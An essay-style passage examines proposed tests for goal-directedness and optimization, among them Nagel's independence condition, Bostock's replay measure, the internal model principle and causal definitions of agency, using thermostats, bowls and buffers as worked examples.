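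If any two independent variables are enough, the bowl passes when it is described by the ball's position and the bowl's curvature instead of by position alone. These are independent because a ball can be 6 cm from the middle of a shallow bowl or a steep one. Nagel could answer that a rigid bowl's curvature is a constant, not a variable. But the curvature of a soft plastic bowl that slowly flattens in the sun does vary, so that bowl would pass even though it is, if anything, worse at returning the ball than a rigid one.

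The redescription fails if the tester asks about the variable that actually cancels the disturbance, which is the inward pull, not the curvature. In a bowl of any given curvature, the position still fixes the pull. The thermostat's counterpart to the curvature is the strength of its response, K. K doesn't depend on the room's temperature, but nobody would call the thermostat goal-directed for that reason, because the relevant variable is the heater's output.

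Requiring independence would exclude the systems the condition was supposed to admit, because a system that reliably corrects disturbances can't have corrections that are independent of them. With a working thermostat, the room's temperature determines the heater's output. When the room is at 18 °C, the heater always adds 1.8 degrees per hour, just as a ball 6 cm from the middle of the bowl always moves at 6 cm per second. Andrew Woodfield made this kind of objection to Nagel in *Teleology* (1976).

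In 1977 Nagel replied that the balance the system itself brings about shouldn't count against independence. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. The arms spread apart as the engine speeds up, and this reduces the supply of steam. When the governor isn't attached to the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, because no law of nature connects the two. The thermostat also passes, because someone can disconnect it and run the heater at any rate in a room at any temperature.

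Bedau objects that a bowl can be broken too. If someone shatters it or slices off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back toward the middle when it moves away. The marble's return therefore depended on the bowl's structure as well as on the law of gravity, so the bowl seems to meet the revised condition.

This objection is less convincing than it looks. When someone detaches the governor, its arms still exist and can take any spread. When someone removes the sides of the bowl, the inward pull is zero wherever the marble lies, so it can't vary. If someone bends the bowl into another shape instead, the new slope fixes the pull at each point. Nagel could therefore require that the correcting variable still exist after the disconnection and be able to vary while the disturbed variable stays the same. The heater's output meets this requirement, but the pull in a rigid bowl doesn't.

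Someone defending the bowl could put it on a stand and, by tilting the stand by hand, give a ball 6 cm from the middle almost any push. But the tilt isn't what returned the ball before anyone touched the stand, so the stand adds a new correcting variable instead of freeing the old one. This objection seems right, but it shows how much the tester has to know. They have to identify the correcting variable, find what connects it to the disturbance, and recognize when they have cut that connection without replacing the system with a different one.

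The condition also depends on a distinction between laws of nature and regularities that hold only because of how someone, or evolution, put the parts together. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel spoke of variables that no known law connects, and that he accepted that this makes the verdict relative to the current state of science. A thermostat contains many lawful connections. In some thermostats, for example, a bimetallic strip bends by a predictable amount as the temperature changes. A tester who treated the strip and the heater as one thing might write a law connecting the temperature to the output, and the thermostat would then look like the bowl.

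Robert Van Gulick suggested instead that the connection between the disturbance and the correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature of the band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These connections are very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal. This seems to rule out complexity as a criterion. It is a weaker objection to independence, because Nagel is concerned with how the parts depend on each other, not how many there are.

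### A chemical buffer

All of Bedau's equilibrium systems in the table are mechanical. A chemical buffer, which is not among his examples, is a harder case because it has an obvious quantity that is independent of the disturbance. A buffer is a solution that resists changes in acidity. One litre might contain 0.1 moles of acetic acid and 0.1 moles of acetate, the form that the acid takes after giving up a hydrogen ion. Its pH is approximately

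pH = 4.76 + log₁₀(acetate / acetic acid).

The two amounts are equal, so the pH starts at 4.76. Suppose someone adds 0.01 moles of a strong acid without changing the volume much. Nearly all the added hydrogen ions combine with acetate to form acetic acid, leaving 0.09 moles of acetate and 0.11 moles of acetic acid. The pH falls only to 4.67. The same amount of acid in a litre of pure water would lower the pH from 7 to 2.

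The amount of buffer doesn't depend on the amount of acid added later. A chemist could have used 1 mole of each ingredient, in which case the pH would have fallen to 4.75, or 0.02 moles of each, in which case it would have fallen to 4.28. If Nagel's condition requires only that some quantity involved in the correction be independent of the disturbance, the buffer satisfies it.

But the amount of buffer, like the curvature of the bowl, determines only how strong the correction is for a given disturbance. The correction itself is the uptake of hydrogen ions, which the chemistry fixes once the ingredients and the added acid are in the flask. The solution above takes up about 99.96% of the added ions and can't take up any other fraction. Keeping the acid and the buffer in separate flasks doesn't free the uptake to vary, because then there is no uptake. The buffer therefore fails the stricter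 version of the condition, as the bowl does.

The buffer also does badly on persistence. The thermostat brings the room back to 18 °C after someone opens a window for a few minutes, but the buffer's pH stays at 4.67 and moves further with each dose of acid. After 0.12 moles of acid, the buffer has almost no acetate left and the pH is about 1.7. A buffer therefore resists disturbances but doesn't recover from them, which makes it more like the bottle cap than it first appears.

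### Whether the condition is arbitrary

Even if Nagel's condition can be stated precisely, it may only record which systems he already believed had goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls it "somewhat obscure" and says it was meant to exclude things like the marble in the bowl. He notes that Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr both assumed they knew which systems were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their definitions against those judgements. Okasha doubts that this was justified, partly because "goal-directed" isn't a technical term in biology.

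In 1961 Nagel had been less sure, and left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. In a passage that Suppes quotes, he pointed out that before Newton people thought falling bodies and rising smoke were seeking their natural places, and that scientists had reclassified some systems as they learned more physics.

I think this worry is reasonable but not fatal.

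A heater that someone can run at the wrong rate is physically different from a pull that can have only one value at each position, whatever we call the two systems.

Mayr instead required an evolved program, such as instructions in DNA, to guide the process, and put things that merely follow natural laws in a separate category. Nagel objected that the knee reflex runs on a program without being goal-directed. He also argued that nobody can observe the program that controls an organism, so people must be judging goal-directedness by something else. Okasha replies that how people recognize a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it one. That distinction also matters for Nagel's own condition. Okasha describes Nagel as looking for a purely behavioural definition, while Lee and McShea place him among those who appeal to internal mechanisms. The condition fits Lee and McShea's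 description better, because a tester can't check it without knowing how the parts affect each other.

Douglas Ehring found a false negative in Nagel's definition in 1984. Nagel required a system to be able to find a combination of variables that reaches its goal, so a system can't have an impossible goal. Suppose the heater in the model can add at most 1 degree per hour. On a freezing day it runs at full power and the room stays at 10 °C. The heater can do no more, so by Nagel's standard the system isn't directed at 20 °C until the weather warms up, even though the unit itself hasn't changed.

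Larry Wright's work raises a problem about which variable to test. He described freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day, and argued that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light constant, while its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that a behaviour's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal. A tester who looked for corrections to the oxygen supply or the number of predators might find none and wrongly conclude that the plankton had no goal.

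Bedau concludes that the bowl is not goal-directed because it lacks value. In his view, a system that keeps returning to equilibrium is goal-directed only if its behaviour is good for something, or at least if someone intended it to be. He does not treat value as sufficient. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance using an organ with a marble-like object inside a bowl-like one. The object moves exactly as the marble does in the bowl, but the organ is part of a goal-directed system.

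This explains why people are more willing to attribute a goal to a thermostat than to a pendulum. But it has a serious drawback as a test of optimization, because it can classify two physically identical bowls differently if only one is useful. It also doesn't exclude the bottle cap, which is valuable to anyone who wants to keep the water. Only the persistence requirement excludes the cap.

### Goals as a matter of degree

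Other philosophers are more willing to count simple systems as goal-directed. Tugby, in *Teleology*, says that thermostats arguably are and that the Earth's water cycle might well be. The biologist Daniel McShea's theory goes further and includes the ball in the bowl.

*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) traces persistence and plasticity to a field, meaning a large structure that surrounds something and directs it. A sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field. If a current carries the turtle away, the field is still there to guide it. The turtle's brain is necessary, but it contains no information about the turtle's position until the field supplies it. Fields can also be solid, like the banks of a lake, which direct rain into the water.

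A ball in a bowl is therefore goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple. McShea and Babcock, in *Elusive but everywhere*, say the same of a falling rock. They think it is a mistake to assume that everything either has a goal or doesn't, and they welcome a theory that brings biology closer to physics.

It is hard to say what the degrees measure. Lee and McShea define persistence as how much more likely than chance something is to move toward its goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by how the length of the path grows with the starting distance from the goal, compared with a straight line. They tried these measures on bacteria moving toward a chemical and on a person following a source of heat. The model ball would get a perfect score on both measures because it always moves straight toward the middle. A bacterium that wanders on its way to food would score lower.

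Lee and McShea don't have to accept that the ball is more goal-directed than the bacterium, because they intend the measures for systems that people already agree have goals. But then the claim that the ball is only minimally goal-directed has to rest on its simplicity, and Bedau's pendulums show that making a system more complicated doesn't give it a goal. Nagel's condition is a better reason to rank the thermostat above the ball, even for someone who accepts that both have goals to some degree.

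Applying Nagel's test requires the third level of access, because the tester has to know which variable makes the correction and what connects it to the disturbance. If that variable must still be able to vary after someone cuts the connection, the thermostat passes but the bowl and the cap fail. Bedau's looser reading requires only that the correction depend on the system's structure, so the bowl passes too.

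## Testing whether the part responds to what it regulates

The previous section's large tank of water at 20 °C can match the thermostat and its heater exactly if a thick metal bar joins it to the room. Heat flows along the bar in proportion to the difference in temperature between the tank and the room. If the bar warms the room by 0.9 degrees per hour for each degree by which the room is colder than the tank, the room follows

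dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + 0.9(20 − T),

which is exactly the thermostat's equation. The tank and bar are a passive equivalent of the thermostat, meaning an arrangement without a sensor or controller that obeys the same equation as a controlled one. With either of them, the room settles at 18 °C on a freezing day and recovers at the same speed after someone opens a window. The tank even cools the room in hot weather.

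A tester can't distinguish the heater from the tank using a record of the room's temperature, however long or precise it is. Disturbing the room doesn't help, because the same equation describes both cases and gives the same response to every disturbance. A real tank would slowly lose heat, but one with 1,000 times the room's heat capacity cools by only 0.3 °C in a freezing week, and a heater eventually runs out of fuel too. Flint's test must therefore give the same result for both. The removal test also gives the same result, since the room falls to 0 °C whichever one the tester removes.

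When the room cools, the thermostat's heater supplies more heat because the temperature reading has fallen, while the tank stays as it was. To detect this difference, the tester has to interfere with the part while it is still working.

### Replaying the part

In 2022, J Bostock proposed a way to do this. He describes a system as a network of nodes, each with a numerical value, such as the temperature of a room at one moment. The tester chooses a part A, a node n to disturb and a later node m to observe, and then runs the system three times:

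1. The tester leaves the system alone and records every value.
2. The tester changes n slightly and lets everything respond.
3. The tester makes the same change to n but forces A to repeat its values from the first run, so that it can't react.

If w, x and y are the values of m in the first, second and third runs, the measure is

Op(A; n, m) = −log |(x − w)/(y − w)|,

in the limit of a very small disturbance. The score is positive if A's response shrinks the disturbance, zero if the response makes no difference and negative if it makes the disturbance larger.

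To test the thermostat, the tester can record the heater's output on a freezing day, when the room is steady at 18 °C. If someone then warms the room by 1 °C, the thermostat cuts the heat, and after two hours the room is 0.14 °C (e^(−2)) too warm. If the heater repeats its recorded output instead, the extra warmth can only leak out through the walls, and the room is 0.82 °C (e^(−0.2)) too warm after the same time. The thermostat's response makes the remaining disturbance about six times smaller, a score of 2.6 bits. Apart from Bostock's own results, the calculations in this section do not come from a published source.

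The score rises by 1.3 bits for every hour the tester waits, so it means little unless the waiting time is given. Using natural logarithms and dividing by the waiting time gives 0.9 per hour, which is K, the strength of the thermostat's response.

Replaying a part gives better results than removing it in several of the earlier cases. When two thermostats shared a room, removing either one lowered the temperature by only 0.9 degrees, so each seemed to do very little. If the tester replays one instead, the other can still respond, and a disturbance dies out at a rate of 1 per hour instead of 1.9. The replayed thermostat scores 2.6 bits after two hours, the same as it does alone. It also scores 2.6 bits with an identical standby unit, provided the replay doesn't trigger the standby. On a day when it is 20 °C outside and the heater is off, removing the thermostat has no effect, but it still scores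 2.6 bits because it would have responded to a disturbance.

The test also gives a sensible result for Filan's liver. If someone gives him £100, his liver behaves the same as it would have without the money, so replaying its states makes no difference to his bank balance and the liver scores zero. It would score well for blood sugar, which livers do regulate.

The Go game is still a problem. Suppose the tester changes one of the opponent's moves and makes Filan repeat the moves he played the first time. Those moves would soon be terrible or illegal, so Shin would take over and probably win. Filan's own responses would therefore seem to make things worse, even though his moves were sensible.

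### Bostock's results

Bostock tried the measure on a more realistic thermostat with limited power. It heated or cooled in proportion to the error when the room was within 1 degree of its 25 °C set point, and at full power outside that band. The score stayed at zero until the room entered the band, because a small disturbance outside it did not change the heater's output, and then began to rise.

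This creates the same kind of false negative that Ehring found in Nagel's definition. If the heater is too weak for a freezing day, it runs at full power even when the room gets slightly warmer, so the thermostat scores zero until the weather warms up.

Bostock got a more informative result by adding up 1 − (x − w)/(y − w) over starting temperatures from 5 to 45 °C. With a maximum power of 1 degree per unit of time, the total after ten units was 19.96 degrees. Halving the width of the band reduced the total only to 19.61, but halving the power reduced it to 9.98. The total is close to 2pt, where p is the maximum power and t is the time. This is because, at the original power, the thermostat can bring a room almost to 25 °C in ten units from anywhere within 10 degrees on either side, a range of 20 degrees.

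He also tested the measure on the Lorenz system, three linked equations known for chaotic behaviour. With one choice of settings, all three variables shrink to zero. Bostock treated the first variable as the part and disturbed the second. The disturbance was larger when the first variable could respond than when it was held to its old values, so the score was negative. He thought this was an important success for the measure because it showed that a system can settle without its variables optimizing each other. Flint's definition would include this system but doesn't describe how its parts affect each other.

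When Bostock disturbed the third variable under the same settings, the differences in the second and third runs had opposite signs for a while, so their ratio was negative and had no real logarithm. Taking the absolute value, as in the formula above, gives a real number, but the score still becomes infinite when one of the differences passes through zero.

With chaotic settings, the scores fluctuated wildly, although most tended to become negative. Bostock checked that the results didn't depend much on the size of the disturbance, and concluded that the measure seemed to be defined even in chaotic settings. He hoped to apply it to neural networks eventually. This is possible in principle, because an engineer can record and replay a network's internal values, but a controller's score in a chaotic environment might change completely depending on when the engineer stops.

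### Parts with nothing to replay

The bowl, cap and tank all score zero when the tester replays their states. The bowl is rigid, so its shape is the same in every run, and a ball 1 cm from the middle rolls back equally fast whether or not the tester fixes the bowl's shape. The cap is also the same in every run. The tank stays at 20 °C, so replaying its temperature doesn't change how the room recovers. The measure therefore distinguishes the thermostat from its passive equivalent, which the tests based on whole-system behaviour could not do.

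A smaller tank, with only ten times the room's heat capacity, does even worse, scoring −0.4 bits. Its only response is to warm slightly when the room does, which slows the room's return. After two hours, 0.18 °C of a 1 °C disturbance remains, compared with 0.14 °C if the tester holds the tank at its original temperature.

But all three would pass if the tester replayed forces and heat flows instead of states:

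| Part | Score after replaying its state | Score after replaying its force or heat flow |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl, after 2 seconds | 0 | 2.9 bits |
| Cap | 0 | Infinite |
| Large tank, after 2 hours | 0 | 2.6 bits |
| Thermostat, after 2 hours | 2.6 bits | 2.6 bits |

The bowl exerts no sideways push on a ball at rest in its middle. If someone moves the ball 1 cm and the tester replays the original push of zero, the ball stays where it is, whereas in the working bowl it would be within 0.14 cm of the middle after two seconds. For the cap, the disturbance is a shake that throws the water upward. A rigid cap pushes back as hard as necessary to keep all the water in. If it could push only as hard as it did before the shake, some water would escape.

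The tester therefore needs a rule for what belongs to the part, and the obvious one is to replay only quantities that describe the part by itself, such as the tank's temperature or the position of the thermostat's switch. The heat flow along the bar doesn't qualify because it depends on both the tank and the room. This rule is close to Nagel's condition that the correcting variable must be able to vary while the disturbed one stays the same.

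The rule can be hard to apply to real equipment. An electric heater's output depends almost entirely on its current, but a radiator full of hot water gives off more heat in a cold room even if the valve doesn't move. Part of the radiator's correction comes from the thermostat, and part is passive, like the tank's. Replaying the valve's position credits the thermostat only with its own part, which seems right.

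### A passive device that moves

A tuned mass damper is a harder case because it is passive but its state changes. It is a heavy weight that hangs or slides near the top of a tall building, with springs and dampers that make it swing at the same rate as the building. When wind makes the building sway, the weight swings out of step with it and takes energy out of the sway.

In one example, a building sways once every six seconds and has a damping ratio of 1%, so its sway shrinks by about 6% per cycle without the damper. The weight has a hundredth of the building's effective mass, and its dampers are set to stop the sway fastest in the long run. A sway of 10 cm then shrinks to about 1 cm in a minute. If the tester replays the damper's original state, in which the weight didn't move relative to the building, the sway is still about 5 cm after a minute. The damper scores 2.5 bits when the tester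 compares the sizes of the swings, which avoids the moments when the displacement passes through zero. This is almost the same as the thermostat's score after two hours, although the damper has no sensor, power supply or set point.

I think it is better to accept the damper's positive result than to call it a false positive. A tuned mass damper responds to the building, which a rigid block of the same weight wouldn't do, and the test detects any response that reduces disturbances, however the part produces it. Requiring the part to supply energy would exclude the damper, but it would also exclude a thermostat that only switches a furnace. Someone who thinks optimization requires more than a helpful response will need another test to exclude the damper.

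### Scrambling what the part's state says about its surroundings

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, interfere with a system in a similar way for a different purpose, which is to find out which of its information about its environment is meaningful to the system itself. They scramble the correlations between system and environment and see whether the system becomes less able to keep existing. They measure this ability by the negative of the entropy of the system's states, so a system that stays in a few states scores higher than one that falls apart.

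In their examples, swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to turn to dust within a year. Moving hurricanes to other places with warm oceans and cool air also makes little difference over an hour, even though a hurricane needs a constant flow of energy. But birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die if moved to random parts of the forest. The information in a bird's memory is therefore valuable to it, while a rock or hurricane has hardly any valuable information. Information can also have negative value, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

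Kolchinsky and Wolpert value information by how much it helps a system persist, so that no outside observer has to assign the system a goal. By this standard the thermostat has no valuable information about the room, because it lasts just as long with a wrong reading as with a right one. The standard suits organisms, but it is too narrow for optimization in general. A homing torpedo uses information about its target to destroy itself, so more accurate sensors would lower its score.

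The method works much better for the thermostat if the tester scores the room instead. Imagine many identical rooms in different climates, with outdoor temperatures spread evenly from −10 to 30 °C. The thermostats keep the rooms between 17 and 21 °C. If the tester gives each room the heat output set by a randomly selected thermostat from another room, the average temperature is still 19 °C, but individual rooms can settle anywhere from −19 to 57 °C, and the entropy of the room temperatures rises by 4 bits. Swapping tanks between rooms, caps between bottles or bowls under balls would have no effect.

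The scrambling has to continue, however, because a thermostat scrambled only once will take a new reading and recover. Kolchinsky and Wolpert make the same distinction between stored information, such as a bird's memory of its food, and observed information, which a system keeps acquiring from its environment. A thermostat depends on observed information. For both kinds, the result depends on the system boundary, timescale and initial range of conditions that the tester chooses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing these to maximize the amount of meaningful information, which might make it possible to find agents automatically.

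### Exact regulation and internal models

So far the thermostat has passed because it reduces disturbances, even though it never eliminates them. Control theory has a stronger result about systems that do eliminate them, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s. As Ruffini (2025) describes it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a controller for a linear system can cancel a class of disturbances completely and robustly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

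The standard thermostat has no such copy, so on a freezing day it leaves the room 2 degrees too cold. Someone could turn the set point up to 22.2 °C to get exactly 20 °C, but the room would be too warm as soon as the weather changed. The reliable solution is to add an integral term z to the heater's output:

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + 0.9(20 − T) + z,

dz/dt = 0.25(20 − T).

Under the second equation, z keeps changing until the room is at 20 °C, whatever the outdoor temperature. If someone turns on this term when the room is at 18 °C on a freezing day, the error falls from 2 degrees to 0.6 after five hours and 0.08 after ten. By then z is close to the 2 degrees per hour that a room at 20 °C loses through its walls.

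The copy is just the equation "rate of change = 0", which a steady outdoor temperature obeys and which z obeys when there is no error. It doesn't work for other disturbances. If the outdoor temperature rises and falls by 5 degrees every day, the room temperature still rises and falls by 0.4 degrees with the integral term, compared with 0.5 without it. To cancel the daily cycle completely, the controller would need a component that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

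The integral term also shows that a thermostat can regulate exactly and still score lower on Bostock's measure. Two hours after a 1 °C disturbance, the room with this term passes through 20 °C, so the score is briefly infinite. The room then overshoots and is 0.14 °C too cold after four hours, when the score is 2.3 bits. The thermostat without the term scores 5.2 bits at that time, although only the one with it eventually settles the room at 20 °C.

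Requiring exact regulation doesn't exclude the bowl, because the bowl exactly regulates the ball's velocity, though not its position. Suppose someone gives the ball a steady sideways push that would move it at 2 cm per second on a flat surface. The ball then follows dx/dt = −x + 2 and comes to rest 2 cm from the middle. The push changes where the ball ends up, but its velocity still returns to zero, as it does under any steady push too weak to move the ball over the rim.

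The principle holds for the ball, because the ball's position is the integral of its velocity. The position builds up until the slope cancels the push, just as z builds up until the heater cancels the heat loss. The ball therefore has the matching mechanism, but nobody would call it a controller. The unheated room also brings its rate of temperature change to zero in any steady weather. Exact regulation is therefore a poor sign of optimization, since anything that settles regulates some variable exactly, while a thermostat that senses and acts on the temperature may not.

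### When a model is trivial

The word "model" makes the internal model principle sound more useful for identifying optimizers than it is. The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, has an older slogan that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, explains that "model" in the theorem only means that the regulator's state is a function of the system's state. He imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is a good regulator, and the angle is a function of where the hole is, but only because the angle never changes. The proof also doesn't establish that every good regulator is a model, even in this sense. It shows only that if there is a good regulator, there is one whose state is a function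 of the system's state.

The internal model principle has stronger conditions, but Thobani thinks they are still too easy to meet. For example, the suspension spring on a bicycle meets the formal criteria for a model of the ground. The height of the ground determines the spring's length, so if the ground levels out according to a fixed rule, the spring's length changes to match. However, the spring contains information about the ground only while the wheel is touching it, and nobody could run the spring by itself to find out how the ground will change next.

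His second example is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed. If the rock also contains something that acts as a clock, such as a radioactive material, one can work out the height of every later wave from the rock's location and the time. The rock's states, grouped in the right way, then match the waves exactly. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that something uses to guide its behaviour. This requirement would exclude the rock, but a tester would need to know how the system works to apply it.

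Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine the assumptions behind the abstract version of the principle. One is that once the system has reached its target, the controller stops responding to what it regulates and runs by itself. They point out that this excludes a controller that has to keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error, such as a thermostat holding a room between 17 and 19 °C in changeable weather. They also find it hard to motivate the assumption that, once the whole system has settled, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of that system.

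*The Internal Model Principle*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, gives a simpler account of the same theorem. If two systems evolve together and one of them runs by itself, then at some level of detail the two match. A reader commented that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, and the writer said that sounded about right. The theorem is more than a definition only because of the claim that real controllers meet its assumptions when they do their job. The thermostat does its job without meeting them.

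*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* instead shows that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The observer takes a regulator in a given state to believe that the environment is in one of the states that can occur alongside that state while regulation continues. These beliefs change consistently as the regulator receives inputs. According to the paper, however, they may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes. The same is true of the bottle cap, whose only belief would be that the water is in the bottle.

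A thermostat's beliefs are less trivial. Suppose it is a steady 10 °C outside and the good set is 19 to 25 °C. If the unit stores a reading of 21 °C from an hour ago, an observer can interpret it as believing that the room is now at 19.7 °C. An observer could interpret a wall thermometer the same way if the tank were heating the room, so the definition would also count the thermometer as a good regulator. Bostock's measure gives the thermometer zero, because replaying its reading wouldn't change the room's temperature. Varied beliefs show that a part's state follows its surroundings, but the tester still has to check whether that state has any effect.

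*General agents contain world models* (2025) also rejects a fixed rule for choosing actions as good evidence of a model. By its theorem, agents that can pursue goals flexibly must have learned to predict their environment. A thermostat with one simple rule lacks this flexibility.

Ruffini avoids having to say what a model looks like by measuring how much simpler the regulator makes the outcome. He compares the lengths of the shortest programs that output a record of the outcome with the regulator on and with it off. The larger the difference, the more information he expects the regulator and the world to share. The thermostat is a problem for this expectation. If the outdoor temperature changes unpredictably from day to day, the thermostat removes about 3 bits from each precise daily reading of the room, or more than 10,000 bits in ten years. Its rule fits on one line, so it can't share nearly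 that much information with the weather. Ruffini's theorem makes such a large difference with so little shared information very improbable for someone who sees only the records, but not for someone who has looked at the thermostat. The tank would produce the same records, so this comparison doesn't distinguish it from the thermostat either.

Engineers use the internal model principle mainly as a design rule. In *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026), interacting agents each use an internal model to cancel disturbances, and the designer has to know in advance what process generates the disturbances. *Convex Synthesis of First-Order Methods for Time-Varying Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026) applies the principle to algorithms that follow a moving minimum. For example, if a program closes a tenth of the gap to the minimum at each step,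 and the minimum moves by 0.1 each time, the program ends up 1 unit behind. Adding an integral term lets it catch up. But the program was already optimizing without this term, so the missing model explains only why its tracking was inexact.

Testing for a response requires the third level of access, because the tester must know which of the part's states can change and be able to replay them. By Bostock's measure, the thermostat scores 2.6 bits after two hours on a freezing day and passes, unless its heater is already at full power. The rigid bowl and the cap score zero and fail, but they pass if the tester replays the forces they exert instead of their states.

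## Changing the goal or what the system's actions do

A thermostat responds to the room, but it always follows the same rule and works toward the same temperature, and most people would expect more of an agent. One further test changes the system's target, and another changes the effects of its actions, both of which stay fixed in ordinary use. The arrangement of the mouse example comes from a published source, but the calculations in this section and the examples with water tanks and chess programs do not.

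### A new target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls an optimizing system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while leaving it equally robust. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because changing a few registers in its memory can make it take the vase somewhere else, but a ball rolling into a valley generally isn't. Flint places a tree in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once. He suggests that retargetability may be a sign of something like an agent. Anyone who can change the target without weakening the system can make it work toward their own goals.

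A thermostat is about as easy to retarget as any system could be. Turning the dial from 20 to 15 °C on a freezing day makes the room settle at 13.5 °C instead of 18 °C, and it recovers from disturbances as fast as before. If a digital unit stores the set point as a number of half-degrees, 20 °C is 101000 in binary, and changing one digit gives 100000, which is 16 °C. A device that does one subtraction and one multiplication therefore ranks above a tree that can regrow its trunk on retargetability. Flint can accept this because he uses retargetability to describe optimizing systems, not to decide what counts as one. But retargetability would be a poor way to identify the most agent-like systems.

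The tree's rank also depends on its age. Every tree grown from seed starts as a single fertilized cell, and a change to one gene in that cell would affect every leaf.

A chess program can become less retargetable without playing any differently. If the program scores positions with a single formula, changing one sign in the formula makes it look for the worst moves instead of the best. Now suppose its owner runs a thousand copies of the original program on separate computers and plays whichever move most of them choose. No small change can give this whole system a new goal, so it fails the test, although it searches as deeply as before. This is a false negative, because protecting a goal from tampering should not make a system less of an optimizer.

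### What "small" is measured against

Tilting a bowl also moves its target. If a shallow bowl is part of a sphere with a radius of 50 cm, tilting it by 2 degrees moves its lowest point by

50 × sin 2° = 1.7 cm,

and the ball settles there instead. In a bowl 20 cm wide, this means lifting one side by 7 mm. That isn't microscopic, but neither is turning a dial. If the bowl weighs 500 g, tilting it takes about 17 millijoules, and turning a stiff dial might take 5. In terms of energy, there is little difference between them.

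A better comparison is with the energy needed to move the ball or change the room's temperature directly. The figures below assume a 5-gram ball, a room containing nothing but 50 cubic metres of air, and the tank from the previous section, which has 1,000 times the room's heat capacity.

| Change of target | Energy to change the target | Energy to produce the same shift directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt the bowl by 2 degrees | 17 millijoules | 0.015 millijoules |
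| Cool the tank by 5 degrees | 300 million joules | 270,000 joules |
| Turn the dial down by 5 degrees | 5 millijoules | 270,000 joules |

Changing the target of the bowl or the tank takes over 1,000 times as much energy as moving the ball or cooling the room directly. Changing the thermostat's target takes about a fifty-millionth as much energy as cooling the room directly. Measuring "small" this way therefore distinguishes the thermostat from the tank, its passive equivalent. But the tank also passes the test if someone adds a second tank at 15 °C and a light lever that swings the metal bar from one tank to the other. The test detects whether the target can be switched with little energy, which doesn't require a sensor or a controller.

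A tester usually has to know the system's structure to know where to make the change. Someone who only pushes a robot around will never find the register that stores its goal. A robot with 8 gigabytes of memory has 64 billion bits, so a million failed attempts at changing single bits would not show that the robot fails the test.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection, that it isn't clear how Flint's property could identify the part of a system that makes the decisions, because changing almost any part affects the outcome. A follow-up post, *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2023), keeps the idea of retargetability but measures it by the changes in goal that an agent adapts to. This makes retargetability one kind of adaptation, which is the basis of the second test.

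### Agents as systems that would adapt

According to Kenton and colleagues, agents are roughly systems that would change their policy, the rule by which they act, if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. But a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it stops the water. For the same reason, the bottle cap isn't an agent either.

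They explain the formal version with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3.

The diagram for this example has two rows of three variables. In the bottom row, an arrow leads from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Above each of these variables is a mechanism variable that determines how it behaves, with an arrow pointing down to it. The three mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. The policy also has an arrow coming from each of the other two mechanisms, because the mouse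 would adopt a different policy if either of them changed. For instance, if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice usually carried the mouse the wrong way, it would do better to go left.

An experimenter finds the arrows by changing one variable while holding the others fixed and seeing what responds. The experimenter can test whether the mouse cares about its position or only about the cheese by handing out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals under five assumptions. One of these, which real mice don't meet, is that every agent always acts optimally.

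This test handles several cases that were difficult for the removal test. Filan's liver would go on cleaning his blood even if good health made people poorer, so it doesn't count as trying to make him richer. Filan himself would play different moves if the rules of Go changed, whether or not a master was waiting to take over. The woman who presses a button that destroys paintings would stop if someone convinced her of what it did, so she doesn't count as trying to destroy them.

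### The reversed heater

For the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. In the model, this change reverses the sign of K:

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) − 0.9(20 − T).

If it is 20 °C outside, a room at exactly 20 °C stays there, but any deviation grows at a rate of 0.8 per hour, doubling about every 52 minutes. On a freezing day, a room that starts at 18 °C falls to 12.5 °C in an hour and 0.2 °C in two. Without a thermostat, it would be at 14.7 °C after two hours. A person in the room would soon notice the cold and rewire the unit, or at least switch it off.

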